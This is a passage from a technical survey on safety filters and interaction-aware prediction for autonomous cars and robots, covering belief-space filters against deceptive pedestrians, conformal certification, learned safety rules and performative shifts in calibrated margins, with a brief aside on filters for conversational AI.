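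Tang and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a collision point from 15 m away, the human's at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s. The human would get there first, so the robot car would normally yield. Instead, its plan was to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reached 10 m/s. The conditional prediction, which took this plan as given, was that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. But when the robot car carried out the plan in repeated simulations, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise began braking much later than predicted.

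Tang and colleagues then looked for the same leak in Trajectron++, the network from the previous section whose forecasts Nakamura and Bansal widened. One of its input channels combines information from the whole ego trajectory and makes it available to the forecast from the start. Using nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, they split each 6-second ego trajectory into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first 2 seconds. Measured by the error in the final position, each of the two later parts improved that forecast about a third as much as the first part did, when they should not have improved it at all.

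Blocking the channel reduced these contributions to zero on average, but it also worsened the network's result on one standard score, which measures how probable the forecast made the actual trajectory. Compared with a network that received no ego trajectory, the leaking version improved this score by 13% and the corrected version by only 5%. An engineer who chose by that score would pick the version that is riskier to plan with. Tang and colleagues therefore propose first excluding from benchmarks any model in which later ego actions affect earlier responses, then comparing the accuracy of the rest.

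A model can also avoid the leak by predicting one step at a time. In *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020), the software calculates where the ego car's next action will take it, and a network predicts how the other agents will respond to the car's new position. The process then repeats. The predictions for the other agents therefore never use an action before those agents could see its effect.

Even with correct timing, cues such as the wave or the glance are still missing, and so is evidence of how people respond to maneuvers that no recorded driver attempted. Tang and colleagues suggest a detector that keeps the planner from relying on forecasts for such unfamiliar plans. *SocialDreamer* (2026) similarly has the planner keep a prediction only if the ego agent's predicted state is likely enough under a model of how ordinary participants behave.

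Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) generalize the objection in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*. Recordings contain outcomes only for the actions that people took, so making a forecast depend on the action does not establish what a different action would have caused. Engineers need explicit causal assumptions, which they can support with interactive simulations or controlled experiments. At the invented crossing, they could send the car first in a random half of the encounters and count how many drivers yield. This would reveal the 70% who yield, but the other 30% would not, so the experiment would have to run at very low speed or on a closed track.

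### Plans that branch on the response

An ego agent does not have to decide at the outset whether the other driver will yield. It can take a first step that is safe either way and choose the rest of the plan after seeing the response. A planner can search for such a plan directly:

> minimize the sum over responses j of p_j · cost(u₀, plan_j), subject to no collision in any branch j

The first action u₀ is the same in every branch because the ego agent must take it before seeing which response occurs. After that, the agent has a separate plan for each response j, which occurs with probability p_j.

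Suppose a car creeps toward a crossing lane at 2 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and needs half a second to detect whether the other driver is slowing. It travels 1 m in that time and another 0.4 m while braking, so creeping is safe if the car is at least 1.4 m from the lane when the half second begins. At 10 m/s, it would need 15 m. If the forecast gives the other driver a 90% chance of yielding and the true figure is 50%, the car will stop more often than planned, but it will still be able to stop before the lane.

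Creeping can also improve the ego car's view. In *Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception*, Jia, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car to make such probing moves. For example, when a slow truck blocks its view of the oncoming lane, the car moves out slightly to see past, then overtakes or returns to its lane. A comparison planner that accounted for every position hidden vehicles could reach stayed behind the truck, and at intersections with very poor visibility it crossed extremely slowly or froze. The probing car stopped any maneuver that violated RSS distances to the others' predicted paths. But Jia and colleagues set these distances loosely, to rule out only extremely dangerous actions, and applied them to forecasts instead of the worst case, so a wrong forecast could still lead to a collision.

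### A worst-case filter underneath

A branching plan covers only the responses included in it. To cover the others, engineers can use the response model in the planner and keep a separate filter that assumes only a bound on the other driver's controls. The planner then decides whether to try for the gap, and the filter checks that the car could still avoid a collision whatever the other driver did within that bound. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer et al., 2022) gives two reasons for a separate safety module of this kind: forecasts are sometimes wrong, and a planner may be too slow to react to a sudden threat.

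With this arrangement, an overconfident response model leads to abrupt interventions instead of crashes. When overtaking, for example, the planner might bring the car alongside a distracted driver because the model predicts that the driver will probably stay in their lane. If the driver drifts over, the filter triggers an emergency maneuver that the planner did not account for.

Hu and colleagues reduce these interventions by including the filter in the planning problem. Their method is known as filter-aware planning:

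> minimize the expected total cost, subject to u_k = filter(x_k, planned action) at every step k

The planner therefore scores each plan based on the actions the filter would allow. A plan that probably leads to emergency braking now scores worse than one that waits a few seconds for a clear opening. The filter still checks every action during the drive, so a mistake in the planner's forecast does not weaken the guarantee.

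An exact solution would take too long, so Hu and colleagues build a tree of up to 70 situations. Planners of this type usually add the most probable responses first, but Hu and colleagues look for responses that lead to clearly different trajectories, since these differ mainly in when the filter intervenes. A laptop took about 60 milliseconds on average to optimize the plan.

Hu and colleagues simulated highway overtaking and an intersection, each with 50 drives from a public Waymo dataset. They compared their filter-aware planner with one that had the same filter and forecasts, plus a penalty for coming too close to the other car, but did not anticipate the filter's interventions. Filter-aware planning reduced the driving cost by at least 16% on average. The recorded drivers could not react to the robot, and the filter-aware planner assumed that they would not. It still did better than the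 comparison planner in 50 further runs with a simulated driver who did react. Anticipating the filter is therefore useful even without a model of how the other driver responds, although Hu and colleagues expect adding one would help.

A human driver cannot be programmed to anticipate the filter. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) changes the filter instead, so that it makes small, smooth corrections to the driver's steering and pedals rather than taking over at the last moment. In a test with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator, the smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving, without reducing the drivers' sense of control. Compared with a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback policy, it increased comfort and the sense of control and was at least as safe. The filter works without a model of the driver's intentions. The study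 does not show how other road users respond to smoother interventions.

### Safety rules learned from drivers

The worst-case filter remains conservative because it guards against drivers who try to cause a crash. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) narrow the control bound by learning from demonstrations what reasonable drivers do when a collision is possible. They assume that safe drivers never enter a situation where a crash is unavoidable. All the recorded actions should then satisfy a control barrier function, which limits how fast a driver may approach danger. They fit this limit as tightly as possible to the recorded actions. The method needs only examples of safe driving, which is useful because recorded crashes are rare.

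The learned bound changes with the situation. It includes hard acceleration by a driver far behind the ego car but excludes it for a driver who is already close. Leung and colleagues then solve the usual reachability game with this bound in place of the physical one.

The limit depends on both drivers' actions, so it matters who has to satisfy it. If the ego car chose first, it could accelerate toward the other car and the game would assume that the other driver brakes to respect the limit. The leader and follower game similarly assumes that others will adapt to whatever the ego agent does. To avoid this assumption, Leung and colleagues have the other driver choose first. That driver may do anything that leaves the ego car at least one acceptable action, and the ego car must then take an acceptable action. They prove that this order gives the more cautious result.

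Leung and colleagues computed the game for two cars over 2 seconds. With the physical bound, 10.9% of the situations on the grid counted as unsafe. The learned bound classified about one eighth of these as safe, including many in which the cars drove side by side in neighboring lanes. Assuming instead that both cars brake fully, or that both keep their velocity, made slightly more of them count as safe. But these assumptions gave the ego car no chance to steer away, so some situations that were safe even in the worst case counted as unsafe. These made up more than 2.5% of all situations, compared with 0.15% for the learned bound.

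They also applied the rules to recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway, where no collisions occurred. The median safety margin was slightly larger with the learned bound than with the physical one, at 4.17 compared with 4.04. At the 5th percentile, where the cars were close to danger, the margins were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.24. The learned rule may make the ego car less overcautious in normal traffic, but this evidence suggests that it changes little in tight situations. Nobody had yet used it to control a car. Its guarantee fails if a driver acts outside the learned bound, so Leung and colleagues recommend combining it with a detector for unusual behavior.

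### Counting on others to make room

Whether a robot should rely on people getting out of its way depends partly on how much it gains by doing so. Human drivers could hardly merge into dense traffic if they never relied on others to make room. Ma and colleagues warn that repeated cautious waiting can end in deadlock or provoke less predictable behavior. Tang and colleagues criticize conditional prediction, but they also expect planners that ignore their own influence on others to be too conservative.

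For most everyday driving, however, a crude forecast may be enough. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports tests of a planner called PDM-Closed in simulations based on real drives. The score combines progress, safety and comfort, and the other cars did not react to the ego car:

| Forecast given to the planner | 1,118 ordinary scenarios | 80 difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|
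| None | 41.1 | 15.7 |
| Constant velocity | 92.8 | 42.5 |
| Perfect | 93.8 | 47.0 |

Replacing the constant-velocity assumption with perfect knowledge of the future added only 1 point in the ordinary scenarios and 4.4 points in the difficult ones. The test does not measure the value of a response model, because the other cars did not react to the ego car. In simulations where they do react, no single forecast can be perfect, since their paths depend on what the ego car does. But the results suggest that response models matter mainly in the minority of situations where one agent has to give way.

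A robot that predicts how people will react to its plan can gain time at their expense. Knödler (2025), in *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, built a planner that predicts pedestrians' reactions using a model in which people move as if forces pulled them toward their goals and pushed them away from one another. She shows that the robot can then guide pedestrians' behavior, but cautions that an expert has to design the cost function so that the robot does not exploit pedestrians' willingness to cooperate.

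Suppose that going first saves the ego car 4 seconds and delays the other driver by 6. If the planner's cost function counts only the ego car's time, the car goes first whenever its model predicts that the other driver will brake. If the function counts both drivers' time equally, the car waits. A filter that checks only for collisions could allow both choices, because neither leads to one. Such a filter can also miss harm to people farther away. Ma and colleagues give the example of a mildly assertive merge that hits nobody but sets off a chain of braking behind it.

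As with robots in crowds, the ego agent can safely rely on others' cooperation only while it could still avoid a collision without it. A car that creeps forward at 2 m/s can meet this condition and still get most of the benefit of cooperation.

Designers must decide separately who should bear the delay if the outcome is to be fair. Right of way settles some cases. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a robot car tries to force its way into a roundabout although the human driver already there has priority. RSS would not let the car take the gap based on a forecast. Where no rule applies, designers have to choose how much weight to give other people's time. Leung and colleagues leave the division of responsibility between the two drivers to future work. People may also yield more or less after meeting the same robot many times, and forecasts based on earlier recordings can't account for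 that change.

### Filters for conversation

Some researchers want to apply the same logic to conversational AI, where harm may depend on what a person does with an answer. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to use a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, so a filter should change the answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the exchange as a game in which the filter must allow for any conceivable human behavior, with an appropriate degree of pessimism. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a filter of this kind that gave driving advice to a simulated person, played by a language model. With the filter, the share of drives that reached the goal safely rose from 45% to 64%, and failures fell from 55% to 25%. When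 the simulated person listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 68% to 57%. The filter received the correct steering action from another program, so the test mainly measured whether its wording could persuade the simulated driver. Real people may respond differently. The distinction between conditional and interventional prediction matters here too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires that developers train an AI predictor to predict what would happen if it gave a particular output, instead of only what tends to follow such outputs in its data.

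## Filters that take account of what they will learn

A car that creeps toward a crossing lane can stay safe because it will know more about the other driver before it has to commit. Most safety filters ignore this future information. Some adjust the control bound as the belief about the other agent changes, but they check each action as if the current belief will last. Suppose a person stepping onto the road might be on foot or on a Segway. Such a filter assumes the car will still be unsure when it reaches the person, so it brakes for a fast rider even if another second of observation would rule one out. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the current belief favors a driver staying in their lane, the filter assumes they will always stay there, and the car may have no safe action left if the evidence changes.

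A belief-space safety filter includes the ego agent's belief about the other agent in the state. It then checks whether the ego agent will learn enough, soon enough, to avoid failure.

### How long it takes to find out

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, worked out how long a robot may need to identify a person's intention. They treat the robot's learning algorithm as a system whose state is the robot's current belief and whose input is the person's movements. Reachability analysis can then find the movements that would keep the robot uncertain the longest, just as it finds the movements that would cause a collision.

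A simulation tested this analysis on a left turn in which an oncoming car might go straight or turn. The driverless car guarded against both possibilities until a set branching time, and afterward against only one. When the branching time was 0.33 seconds, a value chosen without the analysis, and the belief started at 50% for each maneuver, the cars overlapped by 0.76 m on average at their closest. When the branching time was the worst-case learning time, they stayed 0.55 m apart on average. The driverless car also ended up 3.4 m from its goal, compared with 6.9 m when it guarded against both maneuvers throughout. The distances between the cars varied widely between runs, so the cars may still have touched in some of them. The analysis limited how misleading the oncoming driver could be by considering only actions with a probability of at least 27% given the driver's true goal.

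Learning can be slow even when the person is not trying to mislead anyone. In a simulated bookstore, the robot's model predicted that a person would walk to the door. If the person had other plans, the robot needed at least 0.9 seconds to assign 90% probability to this in the easiest places and at least 2.7 seconds in the hardest, enough time for a car at 10 m/s to travel 27 m. Other plans were hard to detect in a cramped corner because every step the person could take there was also consistent with a route to the door.

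### The belief as part of the state

In these analyses the robot could only watch. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, added the effect of the robot's own actions on what it learns, and built a safety filter from the result. The filter works with a joint state:

> z = (x, b)

Here x contains the positions and speeds of both agents, and b is the belief, which assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible type θ of the other agent. In the running example, the types are "pedestrian" and "Segway rider." After the other agent takes an action d, the filter updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

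> b_next(θ) ∝ P(d | x, θ) · b(θ)

Each type has its own control bound D_θ. The pedestrian can cross the road in either direction at up to 2 m/s. The Segway rider can reach 8 m/s, but only in one direction. The filter combines the bounds of all types that are still plausible:

> D(z) = union of D_θ over all types θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

If the probability of a type falls below the threshold ε, the filter leaves that type's actions out of the control bound.

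Suppose the probabilities P follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, centered on the middle of each type's range, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s for the Segway rider. The belief starts at 50% for each type, and ε is 20%. If the person moves at 1 m/s in the direction the Segway can go, the probability of a Segway falls to 27% after one observation and 12% after two. The filter then only has to allow for 2 m/s instead of 8. If the person speeds up to 3 m/s, the next update raises the probability back to 27%, and the filter has to allow for 8 m/s again.

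The worst-case equation from the section on control bounds changes in two places:

> V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) }

The other agent now chooses from D(z), which depends on the belief, instead of from a fixed set. F gives the next belief as well as the next positions, so V(z) accounts for every later change in the belief, including the return of a type that the filter had set aside. If ε is zero, the filter always guards against every type and becomes an ordinary worst-case filter. The 2023 version also requires the car to reach a goal and allows for measurement noise.

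Each action now affects both the physical situation and the car's belief about the other agent's type. The car may choose a maneuver because it forces the other agent to reveal that type, and a hostile agent may give up a direct approach to keep the car uncertain.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) also describes a "belief space safety filter," but its beliefs are about an uncertain physical state. The filter limits the probability that the system enters the failure set at any time during a mission.

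### Trials with a pedestrian or Segway rider

Hu and colleagues first solved a small version with five state variables on a grid, which gives a nearly exact solution. They compared four policies in 1,000 simulated trials each, with ε at 20%. In one condition, the person chose only actions within the inferred bound D(z). In the other, the person could also take actions belonging to types with a probability as low as 5%.

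| What the car guards against | Failures, person within the bound | Average time to finish | Failures, person may leave the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Types above the threshold, dropping the rest for good | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| All types, all the time | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Types above the threshold, with later belief changes included | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

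The times are for the condition in which the person stayed within the bound. In that condition, the belief-space filter in the last row was as safe as guarding against everything and nearly as fast as guarding against only the most probable type. When the person could leave the bound, the filter lost most of its safety advantage over permanently dropping unlikely types.

The larger version has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person, two for the probabilities of the types and nine for the probabilities of the person's possible destinations. That is too many to solve on a grid, so the team trained neural networks to approximate the value function and the policies. They trained the simulated person to make the car fail by colliding or leaving the road.

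In 1,000 trials against this adversary, the belief-space filter was safe 94.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a filter without beliefs. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, a 2026 paper by Haimin Hu, reports that the car completed its task in 99.8% of trials with the belief-space filter and 37.6% without beliefs. These completion rates appear to treat a run as incomplete only if it exceeded 10 seconds. The original results also count failures as incomplete, and by that measure the car finished safely in 94.1% of runs with the belief-space filter and 15.4% without beliefs.

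An exact worst-case filter should not be less safe than one that considers fewer actions, and in the small version it never failed. The 77.7% therefore probably reflects errors in the trained networks, or starting positions from which nothing could guarantee safety, more than a weakness of worst-case reasoning. The results with other simulated people also point to the networks. The filter without beliefs failed less often when the adversary had more freedom:

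| Simulated person | Belief-space filter: failed | Belief-space filter: failed or ran out of time | No beliefs: failed | No beliefs: failed or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary within the inferred bound | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Same adversary, free to leave the bound | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Person walking to a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

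The belief-space filter does best when the person is simply walking somewhere, and it rarely freezes. But it failed more than four times as often as the filter without beliefs when the adversary could act outside the inferred bound. The smaller bound saves time only by excluding actions that a person may still take.

### Deception by movement

Besides running at the car, the trained adversary moved in ways that kept the belief close to 50% for each type, so the filter could rarely rule out either one. In the earlier example, for instance, a speed of 2 m/s is exactly halfway between the centers of the two bell curves, so it is equally likely for both types. If the person keeps moving at that speed, the belief stays at 50% no matter how long the car observes them.

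In one run that Hu and colleagues describe, the person spent the first 4.4 seconds alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car then turned left, which drew the person toward that side and revealed that they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian cannot come back as quickly as a Segway rider could, so the car turned right and passed safely in front. The maneuver came from maximizing V, because the car was safer in situations where the person's type was known. The filter had no separate instruction to test the person.

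Bajcsy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed how a person in a living room could hide their destination for as long as possible: the person zigzagged. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) studies the tradeoff involved in such movements, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker can approach a false target to draw defenses there, but this takes it away from its real target. The defender accounts for possible deception when planning. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) finds that a robot is easier to deceive when the other robot's possible types are hard to tell apart, and that deceiving the other robot in return does not always help.

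Few pedestrians want to deceive a car, but someone who hesitates at the curb or changes their mind halfway across can produce the same ambiguous evidence as someone who does. A filter that guards against deliberate deception therefore also accounts for these people.

Neural forecasters can be misled too. Hu and colleagues connected their method to Motion Transformer, a network that predicts 64 possible trajectories for another car, each with a probability. They left out trajectories with a probability below 5% and drew a small control bound around the action implied by each of the others. The joint state had 200 variables, 8 physical and 192 for the forecasts. In simulation, an adversarial driver could greatly change the forecasts by deviating slightly from the predicted actions. A planner that only replanned with each new forecast failed every test against this driver. The belief-space policy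 slowed down early to leave a larger margin in case the forecast changed, and then got past. These tests covered only one intersection, and the team defined the goal and failure set by hand.

### The inference hypothesis

The exact guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which requires every action the other agent takes to lie inside the bound D(z) inferred at that moment. Before the other agent acts, the belief must therefore already assign a probability of at least ε to some type that could take that action. If this always holds and the car starts with V(z) at zero or more, an exact solution keeps it safe against any opponent, including a deceptive one.

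A person can physically violate the condition, which Hu and colleagues describe as an inferential restriction, not a causal one. The Segway rider in the earlier example broke it by riding slowly for two observations and then speeding up to 3 m/s. The filter restored the wider bound one update later, but for one step the rider was moving faster than the filter had allowed for. The condition can also fail if the starting belief is too confident, the threshold is too high or the bound for a type is too narrow.

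A late correction is sometimes enough. In one simulated run, the car started with a 92% belief that the person would not cross the road. Each of the eight other destinations had a probability of 1%, below the threshold of 5%. The person crossed anyway and later turned back abruptly, violating the inference hypothesis. The car quickly corrected its belief, slowed down and passed safely. In the same scenario, a car that guarded against only the most probable type crashed, as did one that permanently dropped unlikely destinations. The car that guarded against everything stopped and ran out of time. But the 36.4% failure rate in the larger trials shows that the correction often comes too late.

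### Certifying the filter where inference is reliable

The 18-variable filter has no exact guarantee even if the inference hypothesis holds, because a neural network only approximates V. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* certifies such a filter by testing it in simulation. It builds on a method that Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, developed for learned value functions in general. An engineer draws N random starting states from the learned safe set, simulates an encounter from each one, and counts the failures, k. The certificate then gives an upper limit ε_fail on the true failure rate, chosen so that

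> probability of k or fewer failures in N runs, if the true rate were ε_fail ≤ β

The number β is the accepted risk that the sample was unusually favorable. Lin and Bansal prove that the method is equivalent to split conformal prediction, which sets the margins around forecasts.

Hu first applied the test to the whole learned safe set, defined as all states with V(z) ≥ 0.1. In 20,000 encounters of 10 seconds each, the filter failed 438 times, or 2.2%. With β set to 1 in 100,000, the certified safety level was 97.34%.

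Wrong inference caused most of the failures. In 475 runs, the simulated person acted outside the inferred bound, and 338 of these runs, or 71%, ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 runs, only 0.5% failed. An engineer could raise the certified level by requiring a larger value of V everywhere. Requiring 0.7 instead of 0.1 raised it to 98.7%, but this also excludes states in which the inference works well and the filter would have kept the car safe.

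Hu instead excludes the states where the inference is likely to fail. He trained a classifier on one million simulated starting states to predict whether the person's actions would stay inside the inferred bound throughout the encounter. On 200,000 test states, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. The trusted inference region contains the accepted states with a high enough V.

| Where the 20,000 encounters started | Failures | Failures with wrong inference | Certified safety level |
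|---|---|---|---|
| Whole learned safe set | 438 | 338 | 97.34% |
| Trusted inference region | 107 | 101 | 99.21% |

Nearly all the remaining failures followed wrong inference that the classifier had not predicted. Failures that followed correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6, so the classifier apparently screens out some starting states that are dangerous for other reasons.

At the start of an encounter on the road, the car checks whether the state is in the trusted region. If it is, the filter operates normally. If not, the system either doesn't use the filter or switches to a more conservative one that engineers have certified for that state. In assisted driving, not using the filter means handing control back to the human driver. For encounters longer than the 10 seconds covered by the test, the system can repeat the check along the way. At the same certified safety level, this procedure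 rejected far fewer encounters than requiring a larger V everywhere.

The certified level of 99.21% applies only to encounters the system accepts. If it rejects one in twenty and the fallback fails in 10% of those, the rejected encounters alone add half a percentage point to the overall failure rate. A driver who is given control just as someone steps into the road may not do much better than that fallback. The certified level also allows a failure in about one of every 127 accepted encounters. That would be far too many with ordinary pedestrians, but the simulated person was trying to cause a crash.

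### One opponent and a fixed distribution

The certificate holds for the one opponent policy Hu used in the simulations. Wang and colleagues contrast such probabilistic certificates with deterministic ones, which cover the worst case but require a known model of the system or further mathematical conditions. Hu argues that testing against a highly exploitative opponent is still useful, because less aggressive opponents usually cause no more failures. The 2023 trials support this for a person who was simply walking to a goal. But letting the same adversary leave the inferred bound in those trials raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%, so the result of such a test depends heavily on the choice of adversary.

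Like the conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues, the certificate assumes that the car does not change how people behave. This is a strong assumption for a filter that may turn the car toward someone to find out what they will do. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if the filter's actions substantially influence the other agent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for controllers that engineers update in rounds. A conformal threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, so using it for the next one requires an extra margin to cover how far the behavior may shift.

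## When the filter changes the behavior it predicts

Engineers compute a conformal margin from forecast errors recorded while the ego agent followed a particular policy. Once they install the margin, the ego agent drives differently. People around it may then move differently, so the margin may no longer fit the forecast errors. Measuring the errors again gives a new margin, which changes the driving again.

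Suppose engineers recorded roadside pedestrians while cars passed at 10 m/s without slowing. Nearly everyone stayed put, and the calibrated radius is 0.6 m. The car may pass if the radius is below 1 m, so it keeps its speed. Pedestrians then see the same driving as in the recordings. Now suppose the recordings come from a cautious car that braked for everyone. Some people took the braking as an invitation to cross, and the radius is 1.4 m, so the car keeps braking and some people keep crossing. Each radius is accurate for the driving it leads to, but an engineer with only one set of recordings can't tell how people would respond to the other way of driving.

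An interaction-induced shift is a change in other agents' behavior caused by a change in the ego agent's policy. It can make the safety margins oscillate. If a robot passes close to people and they step aside, a forecast that they will walk straight on is wrong, so the next margin is large. The robot then keeps its distance, and people walk straight on. The forecast errors shrink, so the next margin is too small.

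The same circular problem can arise without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which a system must keep its position at zero or above, but its model reverses the effect of the controls. During calibration, the controller happened to push the system away from the boundary, so every run was safe. The margin calibrated on those runs was then used in a control barrier function filter. At the boundary, the filter requires a push at least as strong as the margin in the direction that is safe according to the model, which drives the real system across. The model error there is at least twice the margin meant to bound it.

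### Forecasts that alter their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for machine learning in general and defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends to applicants above a certain credit score. Getting a loan can make a person more or less likely to default, so moving the threshold changes the repayment data the bank uses to set it.

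Perdomo and colleagues define a model as performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The usual way to find one is to deploy a model, retrain it on the new data and repeat until it stops changing. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as the foundational approach.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a stable model may perform worse than the best model once each model's effects on the data are counted. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. In the example of the car and the pedestrians, both margins are stable. If a company starts with the cautious car and keeps recalibrating it, the car will go on braking for everyone, even if most people would have waited for a car that kept its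 speed.

### Recalibrating in rounds

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply repeated retraining to robots that avoid one another. In each round, the agents move with the current margins, which start at zero. The software then measures the forecast errors, calculates a margin for each future step, and moves most of the way toward it:

> next margin = (1 − γ) · current margin + γ · measured margin

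The rounds stop when the margins barely change. In most of the experiments γ was 0.8 or 0.9.

The simulated vehicles crossed a circular area to goals mostly on the opposite side. With two agents, only the ego agent used margins, while the other ran the same kind of planner without them. With three agents, all of them used margins. One method calibrated once, on 1,000 trajectories. A second spread 1,000 trajectories over four rounds of calibration, and a third did the same but also retrained the forecaster in every round.

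| Method | Positions outside the set | Collisions | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents, 15% allowed outside** | | | |
| No margins | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| **Three agents, 10% allowed outside** | | | |
| No margins | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
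| Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two agents, calibrating once was too cautious. The margins were far too wide for the calmer encounters that followed because they came from runs without margins, in which the agents often collided. The ego agent never crashed, but it failed to reach its goal in time in 9.5% of runs, sometimes because the two agents deadlocked. Recalibration prevented most of these failures but allowed one collision in 200 runs, or three with retraining.

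With three agents, the same procedure produced sets that were too small. All three agents changed their driving at once, and 40.4% of positions fell outside sets meant to contain 90% of them. An engineer therefore can't correct for the shift by always adding or always removing margin, because the direction of the shift depends on the other agents on the road and how they plan.

Recalibration alone reduced misses to 11.0%, still slightly above the limit, and the agents reached their goals no more often than before. Only the version with retraining did clearly better. With three agents, much of the benefit came from retraining the forecaster on the new behavior rather than from adjusting the margins around its old forecasts.

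The early rounds were also risky. In the two-agent test without retraining, the first margins were so wide that only 0.2% of positions fell outside them and there were no collisions. The second round's margins, measured during this cautious driving, were too small. 16.6% of positions fell outside them, and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. By the fourth round, collisions had fallen to 0.5%. Binny and Dixit guarantee safety only once the margins have settled, so running the early rounds on a real road would endanger people.

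### When the margins settle

Binny and Dixit prove that the rounds converge if

> L_MPC · L_CP < 1

L_MPC limits how much the agents' trajectories change when the margin changes. L_CP limits how much the measured margin changes when the trajectories do. Suppose a margin that is 10 cm too wide shifts the trajectories by 6 cm on average, and that shift moves the next measured margin by at most 6 cm. The product of L_MPC and L_CP is then 0.6. If each new margin fully replaces the old one, the error shrinks from 10 cm to at most 6 cm, then 3.6 cm, then 2.2 cm. When the product is below 1, the process can settle at only one margin. In the example of the car and the pedestrians, it can settle at two, 0.6 m and 1.4 m, so that example cannot satisfy the condition.

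If the product is above 1, moving only part of the way to the measured margin can still help when the response overshoots. Suppose a margin that is 10 cm too wide leads to a measured one that is 12 cm too narrow. Replacing the old margin completely makes the error grow every round. With γ = 0.5, the next margin is only 1 cm too narrow. With γ = 0.9, it is 9.8 cm too narrow, so the error shrinks only slightly each round. If the measured margin is instead 12 cm too wide, moving part of the way makes the error grow more slowly but doesn't stop it.

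In the three-agent test without retraining, the margins met the stopping rule after about four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue. They conclude that the fixed point, the margin that would reproduce itself, is unstable. The swings were larger with γ at 0.8 or 0.9 than at 0.2. Many of the later margins stayed close to those of the second round, which had met the 10% target. One round with little change is therefore weak evidence that the behavior has settled, and engineers would have to keep measuring after they stop adjusting the margins.

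Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds together with the latest data leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone. Their result concerns predictive models in general and does not establish whether a robot is safe in the rounds before the model stabilizes.

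### A margin for the next change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including the ones before the margins settle. Before deploying a new policy, they add a term for how far the other agents could shift in response to it:

> r_new ≥ q + β · (largest change in the ego agent's actions)

Here q is the radius measured under the current policy, and β limits how far other agents can move from their previous paths per unit change in the ego agent's actions. The inequality is hard to solve because the new actions depend on r_new, the radius the engineer is trying to find. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, but it has to solve the whole planning problem for every radius it tries.

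A faster method assumes that a small change in the radius causes only a proportionally small change in the actions. Multiplying this proportion by β gives a single number κ, which limits how far others can shift for each meter of change in the radius:

> r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r|

If the measured radius q is smaller than the current radius r, the radius can shrink. The distance |r_new − r| is then r − r_new, and solving for the smallest permitted value gives

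> r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with drones, the first radius was 8 m, the measured one was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The new radius is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. This reduction of 4.18 m could shift the other drones by up to 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 m, and the new radius equals the measured 1.31 m plus that shift. Adopting the measured radius alone would leave no margin for any shift.

If the measured radius q is larger than the current radius r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr) / (1 − κ). For example, if r is 1 m, q is 1.2 m and κ is again 0.6, the new radius is 1.5 m rather than 1.2 m, because widening the margin could itself cause a further shift. If κ is 1 or more, no radius is large enough, since each extra meter could move the others by at least another meter.

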